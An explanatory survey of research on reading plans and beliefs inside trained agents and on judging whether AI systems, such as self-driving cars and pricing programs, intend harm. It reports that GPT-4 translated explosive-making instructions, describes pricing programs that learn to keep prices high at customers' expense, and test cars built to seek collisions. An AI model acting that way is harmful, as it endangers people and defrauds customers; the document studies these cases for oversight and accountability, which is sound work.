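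Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design and read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected the channels one at a time and found 59 that carry routes. In a "push right" channel, for instance, the number is high on squares where a box will be pushed to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference in the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

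Changing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than changing its activity through probes. For the agent's own movements, the intervention produced a different chosen move 53.2% of the time with channels and 20.7% with probes, and for boxes, 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that only vary along with the plan. A probe's weights show where information can be found, which may not be where the network uses it.

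The researchers could also see the network build a plan by extending routes outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training, so an observer who watched it choose the shorter of two routes would reasonably infer that it wants to save steps. Its behaviour does show a preference for short routes, but the route channels that hold its plan contain no number for a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one.

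### Where the cheese is

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), looked for goals rather than plans. It examined a network that the CoinRun researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The study used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork where the two routes parted, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. These predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

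About halfway through the network, researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that track the cheese's position. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

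Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal. It seems at least as accurate to say that they represent where the cheese is, and that changing them gives the agent a false belief while leaving its goal alone. An agent that avoided cheese would need the same channels, and the same change would make it move away from the false location. The tendency to approach the cheese must come from the later layers, which turn the cheese's position into moves. One of the study's results supports this reading. When the researchers subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, the effect was often the same as removing the cheese.

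### A winning move that the network does not play

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. On its own, the network receives one position and proposes a move. They wanted to know whether it represents moves further ahead or only recognises promising patterns.

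They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one does not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position that changed the network's preferred move, then copied the activity for one square from the altered position into the original. This had little effect for most squares, but a large one for the square where the player's *second* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Copying that square's activity in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55. A probe could predict the player's second move from the activity with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the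 network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

However, the network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, as a probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

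The network's last layers tend to favour safer moves, and 87.3% of the solutions it missed involved sacrificing material. When the researchers altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it found 71.7% of the solutions it had missed. The network was not trained to be cautious in such positions, since the search that normally supplies its training targets would have put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move.

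An observer who decoded only the look-ahead would have predicted a sacrifice that the network never made. Similarly, a probe of a junction controller might find a plan to clear the side street, even though later layers always override that plan. If an intention has to direct what the system does, a plan found inside a network is only a possible intention until someone shows that the output follows it.

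### When no goal turns up

In Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game, an agent gathers resources, fights monsters and makes tools. One preliminary attempt to redirect a Craftax agent, a network with about five million weights trained for a billion steps, began by looking for its current goal. Probes trained on the network's activity identified its likely goals accurately, but so did probes trained on the raw input, because an agent's surroundings and inventory usually make clear what it should do next. Adding the probes' weights to the network's activity did not make the agent pursue other goals.

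Changing the network's weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. Those weights may evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, or the transplant may only have strengthened a reflex, such as attacking any cow nearby. The researcher found no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected toward a new goal.

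The agent may still represent goals that the failed probes missed, because they tested only the goals on the researcher's list and could detect only traces that a linear probe can read. But there may also have been nothing to find. Like the one-line program at the junction, a network trained on the all-cars goal could give the longer queue the green light without any part of its activity representing the aim of releasing cars. Its goal would be spread through the weights that determine which queue gets the green light, and an observer would have to infer it from the behavior of the whole policy.

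### Expectations that training discards

Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions by estimating each one's value, the total discounted reward they can expect after taking it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that these values do not, in general, reveal which outcome the agent expects. In their example, an agent goes up or down, then chooses again. Whichever way it went first, the better second choice earns 2 and the worse one earns 1. Both first moves have a value of 2, so the value of the starting position does not show which route the agent expects to take.

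The same problem would arise at the junction if the controller looked ahead with a discount factor of 0.5. A value of 6 for a green light could mean that the controller expects to release 6 cars now and none later, or 2 now and 8 at the next step, since 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. Training adds the expected rewards together and keeps only the total.

Yau and colleagues address this by keeping a second record during training, called a belief map. The map records how often the agent expects to reach each later situation and act there, with later visits counting for less. Whenever training updates an action's value, it makes a matching update to the map. In the second case above, the map would contain 1 visit to the situation worth 2 and half a visit to the one worth 8. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, the same as the stored value. The researchers proved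 that the map and the stored values always agree in this way if both start at zero.

They tried this on a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player takes cards and loses by going over 21. One agent, trained on only a small, fixed set of past games, stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it expected to go over 21 more often than a well-trained agent did. Someone who only watched the agent might have thought it disliked risk. Simulating the rest of the game from the same hand would not have corrected this mistake, because a simulation shows what is likely to happen rather than what the agent learned to expect.

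The remedy has to be in place before training starts, so it cannot help with a controller already in use. The exact agreement holds only for tables. Networks start from random numbers, and with them the belief map becomes an approximation. The proof is also limited to what can be recovered from the values, and Yau and colleagues deliberately leave aside the computations inside the agent. The Sokoban network estimates values too, yet researchers can read a plan in its activity.

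### A wrong belief or an odd goal

Reading a controller's beliefs directly could help distinguish a strange goal from a false belief. For example, the controller with the faulty sensor receives only half the true side-street count. If its activity represents a queue of 4 cars as 2, giving the green light to 3 cars on the main road fits the all-cars goal.

The engineer should train the probe while the sensor is known to work, then use it when they suspect a fault. If they train it on data from the faulty sensor, labeled with the true number of cars, the probe will learn to double whatever count it finds. It will then read 4, and the engineer will conclude that the controller has the correct count but doesn't use it.

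*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is the most direct attempt to judge an agent's actions by its decoded beliefs. Its subject is a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, so it is only an indirect guide to systems without language. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Probes predicted what each square contained from the model's activity just before it began to reason. They were right for about 70% of squares, and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions.

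The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, ranging from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in fairly open ones. In those cases, the model seems to have been heading for the goal with an inaccurate idea of where things were. Some matches would occur by chance, since two of the four moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, so the map is an imperfect record of the information the model had. The study also did not establish that the decoded beliefs drive the moves. Replacing activity at a single layer, at the points where the probes had read it, had no effect.

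In another of its experiments, where the method could be most useful, some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. If the decoded map had the goal in the right place during those moves, the key was probably attracting the model in its own right. The model was probably mistaken about where the goal was if the map put it at the key's location.

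Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, apply a similar approach to driving networks that use no language. Some had learned by imitating recorded human driving, and others by reinforcement in a simulator. One set of probes predicted which of 64 areas around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and another set predicted where the car itself would be.

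The networks drove well by ordinary measures, and the one trained by reinforcement learning covered 99% of the distance to its destinations. But before near-collisions, the other vehicle's path often became readable in the network's activity too late to be useful. When Jeon and colleagues altered the activity to correct a wrong prediction about another vehicle, the car's decoded plan shifted to a safer path. This suggests that a car steering towards danger may be mispredicting what the other vehicle will do rather than disregarding the risk of hitting it. The evidence is weaker than that from the Sokoban interventions, because they measured the change in the decoded plan and not in how the car then drove.

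### Who supplies the names?

The engineer at the junction found the trace of the button because they already suspected it. Someone who had never thought of the button would have trained probes for queues, time of day and perhaps the weather, and could have found them all without learning why the lights change. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of a fairly small network and still could not say what 21 of the 96 did.

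The problem is worse if a network relies on something people have no word for. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reconstructed many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, but the reconstructions tended to be incomplete. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched the same program for concepts that human players had not named. To check that these were not statistical accidents, the researchers showed four leading grandmasters example positions for each concept. Afterwards, the grandmasters were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. This kind of test can work for an unnamed concept if people can learn it from examples. Traffic engineers could try the same with a controller by studying sets of junction states that its network treats alike, then predicting its lights in new ones.

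Researchers who study robots have chosen concepts in two ways. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) specifies them in advance so that it can check its readings against known facts. Other researchers let an algorithm find recurring patterns in the network's activity and then interpret them. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity at each moment as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set.

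Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, combine the two. Their robots follow written instructions but respond only with movements. If a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the features, then matched them to a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". They kept a concept as a feature's name only if it was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active in new episodes.

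They then held individual features at a high level to see what the robot did. In one policy, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In another, holding the feature named for one direction *reduced* movement that way from 36% of steps to 6%. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but only the intervention showed which way the feature pushed the arm.

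The features were good at detecting that something was going wrong. In simulation with the second policy, they caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. They were much worse at identifying what had gone wrong. The explanation gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for the first policy and about a third of cases for the second. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list of concepts, which didn't cover enough stages of the tasks.

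They also use a language model to turn the active features into a short written diagnosis. The language model receives only the task, the timing and the feature names that the researchers chose, so the diagnosis is not the robot's own account, though it may read like one. If a name is wrong, the diagnosis will be wrong too, even if it is fluently written.

Researchers can convert a language model's intermediate activity into the words the model would produce at that point, and see whether they make sense. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that these methods depend on a vocabulary people can read, and warns against expecting a robot's policy to contain clean, separate concepts. Actions can sometimes take the place of words. Sandmann and colleagues read a preferred move from each layer of the chess network, and an engineer could read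 a preferred light from each layer of a junction network. This works less well when an action means little on its own, such as a slight change in the force on one joint.

Some structure is easy to recognise even in a network that has no language. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) found that a network controlling a simulated running robot had learned a repeating cycle of phases that people can interpret. But the phases describe how the robot runs, and they would probably look much the same whatever it was running towards.

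Researchers can also find which part of a network matters before they know what it represents. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studied networks with a memory. In a navigation task, one network typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution. When the researchers gave it the memory from a run in which it had already settled, it took about 50 steps. It still took about 50 when they kept only the part their analysis had picked out and randomised the rest.

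An engineer who hasn't thought of the pedestrian button could use the same idea. With queues of 4 and 9, the controller gives the green light to the side street early in the morning and to the main road in the afternoon. The engineer can run a copy of the controller with the morning's inputs and the afternoon's memory. If the main road now gets the green light, the cause lies in the memory. Copying over smaller and smaller parts of the memory narrows down which part is responsible, and the log may then show that this part changes each day when somebody first presses the button.

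## How can an investigator tell intended harm from an accident?

An accident investigator usually starts with one harmful event and a record of what led up to it. That record may be consistent with a system that aimed to cause the harm, one that ignored the risk, or one that could not have prevented it. An investigator who also has a copy of the system's policy can calculate what else the system could have done and run the policy in situations that never arose.

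### A car, a pedestrian and a slippery road

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck hides the pedestrian, and the brakes work less well on a slippery part of the road. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast, and the pedestrian moves a metre or stays put. The researchers modelled this as a Markov decision process with about 120,000 states, and they had the car's whole policy.

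For each state in the sequence, software calculates three probabilities of a collision. P_max is the highest probability that any policy could produce from that state, P_min is the lowest, and P is the probability under the car's own policy. The scope of agency measures how much the car could affect the probability of a collision, and the intention quotient measures where P falls between P_min and P_max.

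scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)

In an invented example, P_max is 0.80, P_min is 0.20 and P is 0.65. The scope of agency is 0.60, and the intention quotient is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A moment later the car is sliding, P_max is 0.92, and both P_min and P are 0.90. The quotient drops to zero, but the drop means little because the scope of agency is only 0.02. For a whole sequence, Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore average the scope of agency and weight each quotient by the scope at that moment. In this example, the average scope is 0.31 and the weighted quotient is 0.73, whereas the unweighted quotient would be 0.38.

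The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Otherwise P_min could come from a car that never moves, and ordinary driving would look dangerous beside it. When the scope is at least 0.5, the researchers count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence of unintentional behaviour. They treat any other result as undecided.

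The recorded sequence had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18. The car behaved much like one trying to cause a collision, but on that road its choices made too little difference to support a verdict. The researchers kept the car's and pedestrian's movements the same but altered the surroundings. They moved the slippery stretch, made it more or less slippery, changed how readily the pedestrian steps in front of cars, and sometimes removed the truck. With five altered sequences added, the quotient was 0.78 and the scope 0.33. With 20 added, the values were about 0.84 and 0.50, which the researchers count as evidence of intent.

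They also compared this car with two others:

| What the car does | Sequences examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | unintentional |

The descriptions in the first column come from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the method. The researchers designed the cars to behave in these ways, so they could check the verdicts, and the scores ranked the cars correctly. But three cars in one scene can't show how often the method would wrongly identify harm as intended.

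The altered sequences show what the policy tends to do when it has more control than it had in the recorded one. An investigator could conclude from them that the car was disposed to hit pedestrians, but still be unable to show that this disposition made much difference on the slippery road.

### High scores without intent

A car could pass both thresholds without trying to hit anyone. Suppose a car is racing to catch a ferry and its policy ignores pedestrians. Just before a crossing, P_max is 0.80 and P_min is 0.10, and at full speed the car would hit someone with probability 0.73. Its quotient is 0.90 and its scope of agency is 0.70. The car that ignored the pedestrian in the experiment had a quotient of only 0.53, but that figure depends on how closely its driving happened to match that of a car trying to cause a collision.

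An investigator can look for situations in which a car that is trying to hit a pedestrian would drive differently from one that is only racing. If the pedestrian is still on the pavement, for example, the car that is trying to hit them might slow down and wait, while the racing car would drive past.

The junction controller is an even clearer example. The shopkeeper's controller always serves the main road, so the side street is certain to get no green light in the next ten decisions. Another policy could guarantee it one. The quotient and the scope of agency for the absence of a green light are therefore both 1, the highest possible values, even though the blocked street is a side effect.

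Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they do not observe the agent's beliefs, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intent. Cano Córdoba's thesis gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80. It speeds up to 80 km/h exactly where it should slow down, so it would seem to be speeding on purpose. Cano Córdoba argues that for other road users this systematic flaw is equivalent to intentional speeding. This fairly describes the danger, but an investigator who has to decide whom to blame or what to repair needs to know that the fault is in the sign reader.

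The result also depends on the model. Under the published formula, the car and the pedestrian have collided whenever they are within five metres of each other along the road or across it, which would include many near misses. If the policy is a neural network, someone must first translate it into a choice of action for each state of the MDP. The thesis calls the three thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand.

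### Would it have acted anyway?

An investigator can also ask whether the system would have done the same thing if its action had made no difference to the harm. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases a definition of intention on this idea, using the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, but not if it could not affect Rufus, so he intends to kill only Rufus. This simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough to act. He would then plant the bomb even if it could harm only one of them, whichever one that was, so he would seem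 to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no reason to act if they were fixed regardless of what he did.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues found that the 2018 definition can wrongly imply that an agent intends something it cannot influence. For example, a video app that aims to keep people watching would do best if the user fell asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the app intends this outcome even though it cannot cause it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to produce that outcome. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can affect.

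Suppose 4 cars are waiting on the main road at the junction and 9 on the side street, and the controller gives the main road the green light. This would be the best choice for a controller with the main-road goal, and also for a spiteful one that earns a point for every side-street car it keeps waiting.

| | Main-road goal | Spiteful goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a green light for the main road | 4 | 9 |
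| Value of a green light for the side street | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if the side street stayed blocked anyway | 0 | 9 |
| Does the controller intend the blocked street? | no | yes |

Under the main-road goal, guaranteeing that the side street stays blocked does not make the other light more attractive. Guaranteeing that the four main-road cars get through would raise that light's value to 4, so this controller intends to let them through. The intention quotient could not distinguish the two controllers, because they set the same lights.

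The calculation requires the controller's utilities, which an observer usually doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees the outcome whatever the system does, then checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They apply it to the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. These agents behaved the same way even with a coin directly in front of them, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for their behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it intended to get the coin.

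They prove that the behavioural version matches the original definition if the system responds optimally to every change and keeps its old behaviour only when that is strictly better. A frozen junction controller doesn't meet these conditions. If an engineer put a barrier across the side street, its cars would stay put whatever the lights did, but a controller that receives only the two counts would behave as before, even if it had been trained on the spiteful goal. Unchanged behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the controller didn't intend the harm.

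A change in behaviour can also mislead an investigator. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The added sentence may simply have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, but the test, read literally, implies that it had intended to teach the user. Changing a car's surroundings can similarly change what the car takes to be true, as well as whether the outcome is guaranteed.

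The definition also covers only direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. Some legal definitions add indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even if they bring no benefit. Under the direct definition, the car racing for the ferry does not intend to hit anyone, however likely a collision is.

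Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately. They define an agent's degree of blame for a harm as how much more likely its action made the harm than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative had drawbacks. If careful driving has no drawbacks, the racing car's degree of blame is 0.73 − 0.10 = 0.63, which is also its scope of agency multiplied by its intention quotient. On the slippery road, the same product for the recorded sequence is 0.18 × 0.73 = 0.13, so the car's policy raised the probability of a collision by an average of 13 percentage points above the minimum.

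These probabilities need not be the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability of harm that the doctor should have known. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could not excuse a car's behavior by pointing out that its software had estimated a low risk.

### Putting a car's program on the stand

An investigator who has the program itself can check what it would do under chosen conditions. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool for this called soid. It treats chosen inputs as unknowns, works out every path the program could take, and turns these paths into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether any input that meets the investigator's conditions would lead to a given action. The answer covers every case within those conditions, whereas a set of test runs covers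 only a sample.

In their example, a car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The researchers trained three versions of the first car in a simulator. The standard one lost reward heavily for crashing, the impatient one earned reward only for speed, and the pathological one earned a large reward for crashes. All three drove into the junction, but different answers to two questions would distinguish them:

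| Car | Could a different signal have kept it still? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | no |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Pathological | no | yes, to lure the other car in front of it |

The tool confirmed the answers to the first question. It then let the other car's position vary as well as its signal, and found that the impatient car always moved while the pathological one sometimes waited. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, but those that covered a continuous range of positions took two to five minutes. Judson and colleagues point out that the standard and pathological cars could both give the same explanation, that going straight was unlikely to cause a crash, so an investigator could not have told them apart by hearing it.

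Questioning the whole program can also reveal an accident. In another of their examples, a program misjudges a patient's health risk. The learned part of the program is correct, but a unit conversion error elsewhere gives it a body mass index that is far too low. Someone who inspected only the learned part would have found nothing wrong.

The method assumes that the investigator has the program and logs that were in the car at the time. A manufacturer that wanted to hide a defeat device could hand over a copy of the program without it, so Judson and colleagues suggest tamper-resistant logging and ways to verify which program ran. The tool cannot yet handle programs that make random choices. The investigator also has to think of the right questions, because without the question about waiting, the pathological car would have seemed only impatient.

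### Two programs that keep prices high

Pricing software can also cause harm. If two shops' programs both settle on high prices, customers pay more, and a regulator may suspect that the programs are colluding. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, in which firms use strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for departing from them.

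Suppose two firms each earn 10 a week at a high price, and a firm that undercuts the other earns 15 that week. If the other firm punishes it with two weeks of low prices, the undercutter earns 4 in each, for a total of 23 over three weeks instead of 30. Without the punishment it would have earned 35, so the punishment keeps the high price stable by making undercutting unprofitable.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported simulations of pricing programs that used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the programs learned to charge more than competitive prices, and each could base its price on its rival's previous one. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. *Algorithmic Collusion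 Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that the rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. Many readers took this as a punishment scheme, and the study became a landmark in debates about competition policy.

The forced price cut is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a record of high prices. But an ordinary competitor also cuts its price when a rival undercuts it. To establish that the response was punishment, an investigator would need to show that it was severe or long enough to make undercutting unprofitable. In some theoretical schemes, a firm that fails to punish is itself punished. An experimenter could also test for this by forcing the second program to keep its price high after the cut and seeing how the first one responds.

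High prices can arise without any such strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites simulations in which simpler programs reached high prices even though they could not punish anyone. It also describes Banchio and Mantegazza's finding that programs learning at the same time can make matching errors in their estimates, which keep both prices high. Abada and Lambin attribute high prices to poor exploration, since a program that seldom tries lower prices may never discover that undercutting would be profitable.

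Calvano and some of the same colleagues later defended their result as genuine collusion, citing the response to the forced cut and how the outcome depended on how heavily the programs weighted future profit. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adopts their distinction between genuine collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, and spurious collusion, in which programs fail to find a profitable price cut. It proves that Q-learning programs can lock in high prices and classifies this as spurious collusion.

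Researchers disagree about how much these experiments reveal about real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and reports that the collusion disappears when the programs explore enough. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites evidence that companies use such algorithms. Assad and colleagues also linked collusion in the German petrol market to pricing software that became widely available in 2017. A regulator with only those petrol prices could not force a price cut to see how the software responds, and would have trouble telling punishment from poor exploration.

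### What the law can use

The law has no settled test for an algorithm's intent. Judson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the rules on liability for automated decisions were still being developed, and Cano Córdoba reported in a 2025 thesis that there was still no comprehensive framework. The intention quotient and the questioning of programs are researchers' proposals for how a court or review board might assess intent.

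Courts face a similar problem with people, because nobody can replay a defendant's thoughts. Judson and colleagues explain that a court instead decides whether the facts are consistent with the defendant having acted on purpose. They quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Judson and colleagues would judge a program in the same way, but hold the person or company that controls it responsible, as happened with Volkswagen.

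Cano Córdoba suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, which is stricter in criminal trials than in most civil ones. This is hard because a quotient of 0.84 does not mean that intent is 84% likely. If very few collisions are intended, most high scores may come from cars that intended no harm, as with the November outages. A court would need to know how often systems that intended no harm score that high, and nobody has measured this.

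Competition regulators might be able to avoid the question of intent. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes an audit based on a seller's "calibrated regret", which is roughly how much more it could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one. If a seller earned 50 a day by charging 10, but would have earned 60 a day by charging 9, its regret is 10 a day. The data rarely show exactly what other prices would have earned, so the auditor uses the highest regret consistent with the data.

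Hartline and colleagues present this audit as a possible per se rule, which prohibits conduct without requiring proof of its purpose. A seller would fail the audit whether its program passed up profitable price cuts to avoid punishment or had never learned that lower prices were more profitable. An honest seller would also fail if it had too little data to rule out high regret.
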